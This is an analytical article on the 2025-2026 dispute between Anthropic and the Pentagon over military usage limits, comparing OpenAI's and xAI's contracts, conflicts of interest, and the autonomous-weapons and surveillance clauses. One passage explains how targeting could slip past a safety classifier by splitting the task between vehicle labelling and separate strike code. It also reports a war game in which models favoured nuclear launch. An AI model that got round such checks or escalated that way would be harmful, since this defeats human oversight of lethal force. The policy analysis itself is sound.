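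Her objection goes back to her earlier academic work. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compared AI with nuclear technology, for which early risk analyses established how much danger society would accept. They argued that no such agreement exists for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, skewed by talk of an arms race. They want the public to decide, through democratic debate, how much harm to human life is acceptable.

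Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how often a model will make mistakes with how many mistakes are acceptable. A company can be the best source on how often its next model will misidentify a vehicle, but it has no special authority on how many such errors are acceptable in a war. Under the released wording, companies supply forecasts but do not decide what error rate is acceptable. Still, officials who depend on a company for the forecast will find it hard to challenge its view of what is acceptable. The network break-ins support both sides. They showed that the companies had not controlled their models, as Khlaaf argues, but outsiders learned of the break-ins from the companies' own disclosures.

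The Pentagon could reduce the conflict of interest by asking for the underlying test results as well as the forecast, and by paying someone with no product to sell to repeat the tests. Whether it does so under these agreements is not public.

### Claude Gov and its approvals

Anthropic said its first federal deployments had begun more than a year before its July agreement. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov models through partner platforms since March 2025, and Anthropic announced them that June. It said they were better at reading intelligence and defence documents and refused less often when given classified material.

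Caution makes sense when a commercial model is given a document marked "secret", because the user may have stolen it. But an analyst with a clearance is allowed to read the same document, and a refusal only wastes her time. Anthropic could therefore make the model refuse less often without changing its own view of how the military should use it. The contract kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

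This work relied on several approvals. The Top Secret facility clearance that Anthropic received after 18 months of vetting applies to the company. The Pentagon's security agency grants such clearances after looking at matters such as who owns and runs a firm and whether it can protect secrets. Individual employees need personal clearances as well. The approvals of June 2025 applied to Claude as a cloud service. They included the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 and the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. None of these approvals establishes that a model gives accurate answers, so a command that wants to use Claude for a particular job still has to test it on that job.

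The approvals later became evidence in the California district court, which noted that the Pentagon had granted the facility clearance while Anthropic's usage limits were in force and had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over those limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is good evidence that the Pentagon did not at first regard the limits as a danger, since it had 18 months to read the usage policy. It is weaker evidence on whether the Pentagon could have come to distrust the company later, because the clearance was granted before then.

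In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil followed in the autumn and reopened the question of limits on Claude's use.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025, three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were to serve part-time as senior advisers in a unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. The four were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

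In October 2024 Sankar was already arguing that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon should come back together after years of distrust, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The armed forces have long given doctors and lawyers direct commissions, but starting as a lieutenant colonel was more unusual, because a career officer normally needs around 16 years to reach that rank. Less than two years before the appointments, OpenAI's and Meta's published rules had banned military uses of their models.

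The Army said it would keep the four away from projects that could profit them or their employers. Reserve officers on active duty solely for training also count as special government employees, so the federal criminal statute on financial conflicts covers them as it covers most outside members of advisory boards. The statute still allows an officer to advise the Army to rely more on commercial software, even if he sells commercial software the rest of the year. Unlike an advisory committee, he can give that advice to a general in private.

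There is little reason to connect Weil's commission with OpenAI's award, despite the suggestive timing. The award came from the CDAO, not the Army, and followed a competitive solicitation that must have begun well before June. Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling without having an executive in the detachment. A company could more plausibly gain an executive who knows what the Army needs and whom to call about it.

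### Former officials and former executives

Companies and the Pentagon also recruit from each other for permanent jobs, board seats and advisory posts.

| Person | Company role | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI board member since June 2024 | Head of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency until February 2024 |
| Patrick Shanahan | Member of Anthropic's advisory council, announced August 2025 | Acting Secretary of Defense in 2019 |
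| David Cohen | Member of the same council | Deputy director of the CIA until January 2025 |
| Emil Michael | Senior executive at Uber until 2017 | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering since May 2025 |
| Cameron Stanley | Manager at Amazon Web Services | Head of the CDAO since January 2026 |

Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council reverses the arrangement of the Pentagon's boards, since former officials advise a company. Its first members also included two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester. Anthropic chooses the members and does not have to publish their advice. Shanahan is a striking choice because he criticised Google before the Senate in 2019. He could presumably tell Anthropic how a defence secretary reacts when a supplier sets conditions.

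Federal law lets former officials work for any employer but restricts what they may do for it. They may never represent it to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part while in office. Generals and admirals of the two highest ranks may not lobby the Pentagon for two years after retiring. Former officials may still join a board or explain to colleagues how the Pentagon works, which is much of what makes them worth hiring.

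Nakasone's case shows how little outsiders can check. OpenAI won its Cyber Command contract in October 2025, about 20 months after he gave up that command, so the two-year ban on lobbying still applied to him. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest, and the company did not respond. There is no public evidence that Nakasone had anything to do with the contract, though OpenAI could easily have said so if it had kept him out of it.

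Officials who arrive from industry face a different set of rules. They need a waiver to work on matters that affect their own investments, and for a year they must normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The one-year restriction matters for someone like Stanley, whose former employer sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* mentions Michael's time at Uber, but the restriction did not affect him because he had left the company eight years before he joined the Pentagon.

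Michael's background in technology did not make him more sympathetic to a supplier's conditions, and Anthropic had a confrontation with him despite its well-connected council.

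## Autumn 2025 to February 2026: the negotiation over "any lawful use"

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform meant to bring generative AI to the whole department. Five months later Hegseth ordered the department to exclude the company, but the two sides kept exchanging contract drafts for several days.

### The demand and the two limits

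GenAI.mil opened to the Pentagon's 3 million personnel in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Until then, the Pentagon had used Claude through partner platforms whose terms included Anthropic's limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that to the company's knowledge the Pentagon had not objected to those limits. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

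The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, though the judge did not list them in her account of the talks. The terms in force in January 2026 already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which gives some idea of how far the company had moved. Anthropic kept two limits, but by its own account it also offered to allow missile defence, which its limit on autonomous weapons might otherwise have ruled out.

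One was on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He objected that current models are not reliable enough, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He said that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

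This limit is stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Sending a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley might satisfy the directive, but Anthropic's terms seem to bar Claude from running that drone, because no person chooses the individual targets.

The other limit was on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, but he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better engineering could reduce that risk, but it would not change which records the government is allowed to buy.

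### The emails

From 4 December Amodei and Michael discussed these limits by email and exchanged draft wording. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

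Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon makes no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which was a problem for any exception limited to defence. He had a point, because the same anti-missile battery can protect a city or an army advancing on one. At one stage he offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

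On 15 February, Amodei wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the email's opening. The two sides also disagreed on substance. Amodei later objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", in an exchange that The Next Web dates to the day before Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

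Michael also had a possible conflict of interest, since financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that he later said on a podcast that he was "not biased" and wanted every company's models. His stock was a good reason to put someone else in charge of the talks, but it is weak evidence about why they failed, since Hegseth took the same position and applied it to every supplier.

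### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

Hegseth turned the demand into general policy during the talks. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the official in charge of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. Michael now needed an exception from Hegseth to accept Anthropic's two limits.

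Other parts of the memorandum help to explain why Anthropic would not rely on the Pentagon's caution. One of the memorandum's seven lead projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). This wording puts AI close to the decision to attack, though it does not show that the Pentagon planned to let a model attack without human approval. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of a model not doing what people intend.

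Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

### Two disputed conversations

At a meeting on 4 December, Michael asked what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said that the company offered an exception for missile defence.

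A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), summing up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. In March, Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for permission to go beyond a red line.

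The California district court, which had months of emails and draft contract language before it, found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic ever proposed real-time approval as a contract term, although Amodei may have said something careless in a meeting. Or he may have meant that the two sides could negotiate further exceptions in advance, and Michael may have thought he meant during an attack. If Michael heard correctly, his concern would have been reasonable, because there is no time to negotiate an exception in the minutes before a missile lands.

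The other dispute was about the raid in January 2026 in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played, and a senior Palantir executive, alarmed by the apparent disapproval, told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern.

In another court declaration, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a comment to a software vendor, whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. This is almost certainly the same episode. The California district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company did not object to it.

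Michael's own memo justifying the designation described Claude's use in the raid as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms, so those terms had not obstructed it. The Pentagon could still worry that a company that asks about one operation will object to the next. But Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, and asking a contractor is one of the few ways it can learn whether customers are following its terms. If the Pentagon treats such questions as disloyal, Anthropic has to choose between checking whether its limits are followed and keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

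### The last week of February

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth at the Pentagon's request for a decision. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

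He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract, as Fortune (2026) noted, but these threats also endangered its business with other customers.

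On Thursday Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, posted that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. It wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", which he called "a simple, common-sense request". Later that day Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and offered to keep Claude available on its proposed terms while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. That evening Michael accused him on X of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the US military himself. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer.

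At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time.

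A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with it. On its face, the ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. "This decision is final," he wrote. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards.

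But the talks continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and appeared to attach new contract language. When Amodei said publicly that the two sides had been having productive conversations, Michael posted that there was "no active" negotiation, according to Fortune (2026). Michael's statement may have been true by the time he posted it, but his email supports Amodei's account of the days before.

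Political hostility probably contributed to the severity of the response. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic had backed an AI safety bill in California, opposed exports of American AI chips to China and hired several former Biden officials. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" the previous October. Anthropic had tried to improve relations, for example by adding a former official from Trump's first term to its board. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". The Pentagon's objection to the two limits was real, since Michael had pressed it in private for months, but politics better explains why officials did more than end the contract.

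### Elected officials and a supplier's veto

The government's case began with democratic accountability for war. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the secretary of defense, and Congress can question them both, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Michael also argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology.

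The government also objected that the limits would give Anthropic some control over military operations. A company that sells rifles to the Army does not decide which battles the Army fights, and Pentagon officials saw no reason to treat software differently. If Anthropic could impose two limits, other suppliers could impose their own, and an officer using a system that contains several models might have to follow several companies' rules. Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

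Finally, officials argued that troops cannot depend on terms that might apply mid-operation. Suppose Claude is helping to defend a base against a swarm of drones too large for people to handle, and the operators want it to choose targets. A contract lawyer may need a day to decide whether this is missile defence or lethal autonomous warfare. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. He added that the department had to obey the law regardless of Anthropic's policy.

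Anthropic accepted much of the argument about accountability. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could choose suppliers who shared its views. But officials' authority over war does not by itself oblige a company to sell them a product for every use. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thought that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it should "cancel the contract". The Pentagon could then buy another model, and voters could judge the result.

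This reply is weaker if the Pentagon has no other model to buy. Claude was among the few models available for classified work during the talks, so Anthropic's refusal could have had some of the practical effect of a veto. But by late February xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified systems, and officials said other companies were close. If the worry is dependence on one company, the natural remedy is to have several suppliers, which Michael said he wanted, and that does not require every supplier to accept every use.

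The word "veto" also describes real-time approval much better than it describes a term both sides signed in advance. Anthropic could neither enforce its limits on a classified network nor shut down a model mid-operation. But the contract would still bind the Pentagon, so the operators defending the base might hesitate. The best solution is to agree on precise wording before anyone needs it. Anthropic said it offered such wording for missile defence, but no list of exceptions will cover every emergency.

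The Pentagon had a better argument about future models. Hegseth's memorandum made delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a main criterion for choosing AI suppliers, so the Pentagon needs its suppliers' continuing cooperation. A company that objects to how officials used one model can withhold the next. Amodei's offer to keep Claude available during a transition addressed the risk of a sudden cut-off, but the Pentagon would still have had to replace systems built around Claude.

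Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to do either of the banned things. If that assurance was sincere, either side could have conceded the point and given up little. They fought hard over the limits because each was protecting itself against what the other might do later. Amodei said he knew of no case in which a user had run into the two limits, according to Fortune (2026). He was poorly placed to know about classified use, but the court's account of the dispute does not mention a blocked operation either.

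### Reliability and gaps in the law

Amodei's claim that models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is well supported. The California district court accepted that models can make skewed or mistaken judgments, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a recent war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly favoured launching nuclear warheads. A simulated nuclear crisis is very different from distinguishing a tank from a tractor, but the result does not support removing human control.

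However, this does not mean that a contract has to ban the use. "Any lawful use" would have allowed, but not required, the Pentagon to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon tests models before approving them for operations. To justify a ban, Anthropic also needed a reason to doubt that the Pentagon would be careful enough. Hegseth gave it one by putting speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment". Anthropic may also know more than a customer about how its models fail, though it could share that knowledge without insisting on a ban.

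The same unpredictability later became an argument against Anthropic. At a hearing in the Washington appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for the Pentagon to be cautious with any AI model, but it weakens the case for demanding fewer limits, since a model that might not do what the government wants is a poor choice for controlling a weapon that nobody supervises.

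The argument about surveillance depends on gaps in the law. Michael said the Pentagon would follow the law, but Amodei objected that the law allows too much. Congress wrote most of the rules before software could turn millions of bought records into profiles of everyone in a city, so its silence on that practice is not good evidence that elected officials considered and approved it. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed the government's purchases of such data.

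On the other hand, Congress could have banned those purchases and has not. A company that sets its own rules instead is deciding a question that belongs to elected lawmakers, even if only for its own product. Amodei largely conceded this, telling an interviewer that it was not tenable in the long term for private companies to decide these questions, and that Congress needed to act but was slow. Lawfare, quoted by Albergotti, also complained that "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a chief executive was setting the terms.

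This concession does not make Anthropic's refusal wrong in the meantime. If the law is out of date, "any lawful use" would let the Pentagon decide what happens until Congress changes it. A company's refusal is easier to undo than surveillance that has already happened, because the government can still use another product or ask Congress for a clear rule. The case for the limit on surveillance therefore seems stronger than the case for the limit on weapons, where Pentagon testing could in principle resolve Anthropic's objection.

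### Excluding a company and compelling it

The Defense Production Act is a Cold War law that lets the government require companies to prioritise orders for national defence. Experts disagreed about whether officials could use it to take control of an AI model, and its use to remove a supplier's restrictions was untested. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, called the threat "a literal nuclear option" that should worry other companies. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the law and thought this might suit both sides, because Anthropic could comply without having agreed.

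Amodei called the threats of compulsion and exclusion "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it. The California district court made much the same point.

The threats do not necessarily conflict. A government that badly needs a product but distrusts the company that makes it might force the company to keep supplying it while looking for a replacement. According to Heck, Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives, although a senior official told Albergotti that the Pentagon would do both.

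The conflict comes from the legal meaning of "supply chain risk". One of the laws Hegseth used defines it as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, secretly add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Michael described this kind of danger when he said on the podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to give false answers on purpose. If he feared that from Anthropic, forcing its engineers to prepare a new version of Claude would have made the danger worse.

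Compulsion and exclusion are much more consistent if the Pentagon actually feared that Anthropic would restrict or withdraw its product. But in that case, the Pentagon was worried about an uncooperative supplier rather than a saboteur, and it could have ended the contract under ordinary purchasing rules. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designations were legal.

Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, but his order also required the company to provide its services for six more months. A gradual phase-out made practical sense, because removing Claude overnight could have disrupted the units that relied on it. But the phase-out is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning, in his memo of 2 March, that Anthropic might alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The military was still using Claude in its war with Iran that month.

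## February to summer 2026: the terms other companies accepted

While Hegseth was threatening Anthropic, the Pentagon was looking for models to replace Claude on classified networks. xAI was the first to agree. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement covering Grok and accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The Pentagon had also revived its talks with OpenAI, though a source said the two sides were "not close to getting a deal". They signed a deal four days later, and OpenAI announced it within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic.

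OpenAI says it has three red lines, which bar its models from carrying out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over. The Pentagon could accept them from OpenAI largely because the wording in its contract is different.

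### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. The first extract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examined the wording clause by clause and found that these qualifications add almost nothing. Operational requirements are whatever an operation requires, and the military could write the protocols itself.

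The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's red line has no such condition. The contract also bars automating high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already require a person's approval. A system for scoring citizens, OpenAI's own example, would fall outside that ban if no rule required a person to approve its decisions.

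The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied intelligence work to existing law, such as the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Critics said these limits were too loose. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. Language added on 2 March bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It also says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data.

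The mention of commercial data is probably the most valuable thing OpenAI obtained. The Pentagon considers buying such data lawful, so the addition appears to forbid something that a bare "any lawful use" clause would allow. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon said the agency's lawyers had approved. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cited this to show that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, was wrong to claim on X that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to gather or analyse commercial data at scale.

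But the word "intentionally" weakens the ban. Intelligence agencies often gather information about Americans while targeting foreigners, which they call incidental collection. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the wording could make compliance depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of its effect on the people in the data. Tillipman also found it unclear whether the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", reinforces the ban or limits it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance", a term the published text does not define.

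OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The new contract language OpenAI published omits this exclusion. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Mulligan told one critic on X that she had no obligation to share the wording. Even if the exclusion is binding, it covers only those agencies. The contract has a separate clause on "intelligence activities", so OpenAI presumably expected other parts of the Pentagon to carry some out.

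### A weapon that needs no approval for each strike

Suppose the Pentagon wants to send drones over a stretch of coast for two hours to destroy mobile missile launchers. An officer chooses the area, the time and the type of target. The drones send images to an OpenAI model in a government data centre. The model picks which vehicles to attack, and nobody confirms its choices. The system has passed its tests and a senior review under Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

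The contract would probably allow this. A Pentagon lawyer could say that the model does not direct the drones "independently", because an officer planned the mission. Even if the model does direct them independently, the ban applies only where a rule requires human control, and the directive doesn't require it for individual strikes. OpenAI could reply that the "appropriate" human judgment required by the directive is itself a form of human control. But a weapon that had passed the directive's review would already have met that standard, so on either reading the clause forbids nothing that Pentagon policy allows. As Warren pointed out to Hegseth, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, seem to have banned such missions.

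OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons, mainly because its contract covers only models in the cloud. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself. The cloud-only limit does rule out some designs. A drone that depends on a distant server is useless once the enemy jams its radio link, and a missile interceptor may not have time to wait for an answer. But The Decoder noted that a drone can take its targeting decisions from a model on a server, and that a connection to a server does not mean a person is involved in the decision. The drones over the coast could work this way as long as their link holds.

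The remaining barriers are the model's refusals and the safety stack, which OpenAI runs. A classifier might well recognise and block a stream of aerial images, each with a request to choose a target. The targeting would be harder to detect if a contractor's software used the model only to label vehicles, and a separate program launched an attack whenever the label was "missile launcher". OpenAI's security-cleared engineers could spot this arrangement if they worked on that system. The company would then have to decide whether to block a mission that its contract seems to permit.

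### Whether the contract fixes today's law in place

OpenAI says this contract holds the Pentagon to current standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the laws and policies change, because it refers to them "as they exist today". Mulligan wrote that OpenAI "intended" the phrase "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The wording matters because the Pentagon writes Directive 3000.09 itself, and in June President Trump ordered it to produce a new version.

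Howard and Versweyveld argued that American courts would read the contract differently. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During a banking crisis, federal regulators promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld wrote that the Court took this phrase to include future statutes. They added that parties who want a contract to follow only the law in force at signing normally say so in a special clause, and OpenAI has published no such clause.

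Some of the other cases cited seem less relevant. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railway no longer had to honour the couple's. The case shows that a contract cannot stop Congress from making the law stricter, but OpenAI is worried about the law becoming looser. A buyer can promise to keep to an old, strict standard after the law relaxes, just as a builder can promise to exceed the building code, so OpenAI could have asked for the protection it describes.

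However, most of the published wording does not provide it. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date attached. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Howard and Versweyveld that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". An expert quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) also saw nothing in the released text to prevent this.

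OpenAI's best support is a sentence that cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, and says that AI in autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence as only describing current policy, but a court might read it as a promise, because the date would otherwise have little effect. If so, the drones over the coast would still need testing to the 2023 standard after the directive changed, but the new version would determine whether anyone had to control them.

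In a public question session, someone asked Altman whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal. He answered, "Yes, I am," according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). He said OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

### Who can see misuse and stop it

Anthropic's contract banned more than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no means of enforcing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude. In February, OpenAI criticised other developers on similar grounds, writing that they had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, a description that largely fits Claude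 Gov.

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It says it runs and updates the classifiers, supplies only models with safety training, and keeps cleared staff involved. The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, supports part of this account. It allows OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands, among other places, and has a section called "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets OpenAI oversee the Pentagon's use of the system.

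In a memo to employees on 27 February, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". Altman responded by indirectly criticising Anthropic's politics, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI answered the criticism of its safeguards by claiming that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

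Amodei's charge fits the weapons clause, which sounds like a ban but mostly restates Pentagon policy. The charge seems too harsh on the safety stack. Software that can block a prompt offers a kind of protection that Anthropic's contract never did, if it detects misuse and OpenAI is free to act on what it detects.

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asked which part of the contract would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. She noted that Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he demanded models "free from usage policy constraints", could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI,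 to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If the Pentagon can switch to xAI's Grok whenever an OpenAI classifier blocks a use it wants, OpenAI has a reason to make its classifiers less strict.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman replied that by then the misuse would already have happened. She also cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it during the Iran war. OpenAI's deal amends its 2025 prototype agreement, and the statute that gives ordinary federal contractors a dispute procedure does not cover such agreements. The company therefore has only the remedies it negotiated, and those are not public.

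The Pentagon's acceptance of these terms is hard to reconcile with its complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. OpenAI says it can block prompts on a classified network, which Anthropic could not have done. Perhaps Pentagon officials expected OpenAI's classifiers to interfere very rarely. They may also have cared more about who defines acceptable use, which OpenAI's contract mostly leaves to the government.

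### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A version of the contract labelled P00003, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, raises doubts about how often OpenAI's military models would refuse requests. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

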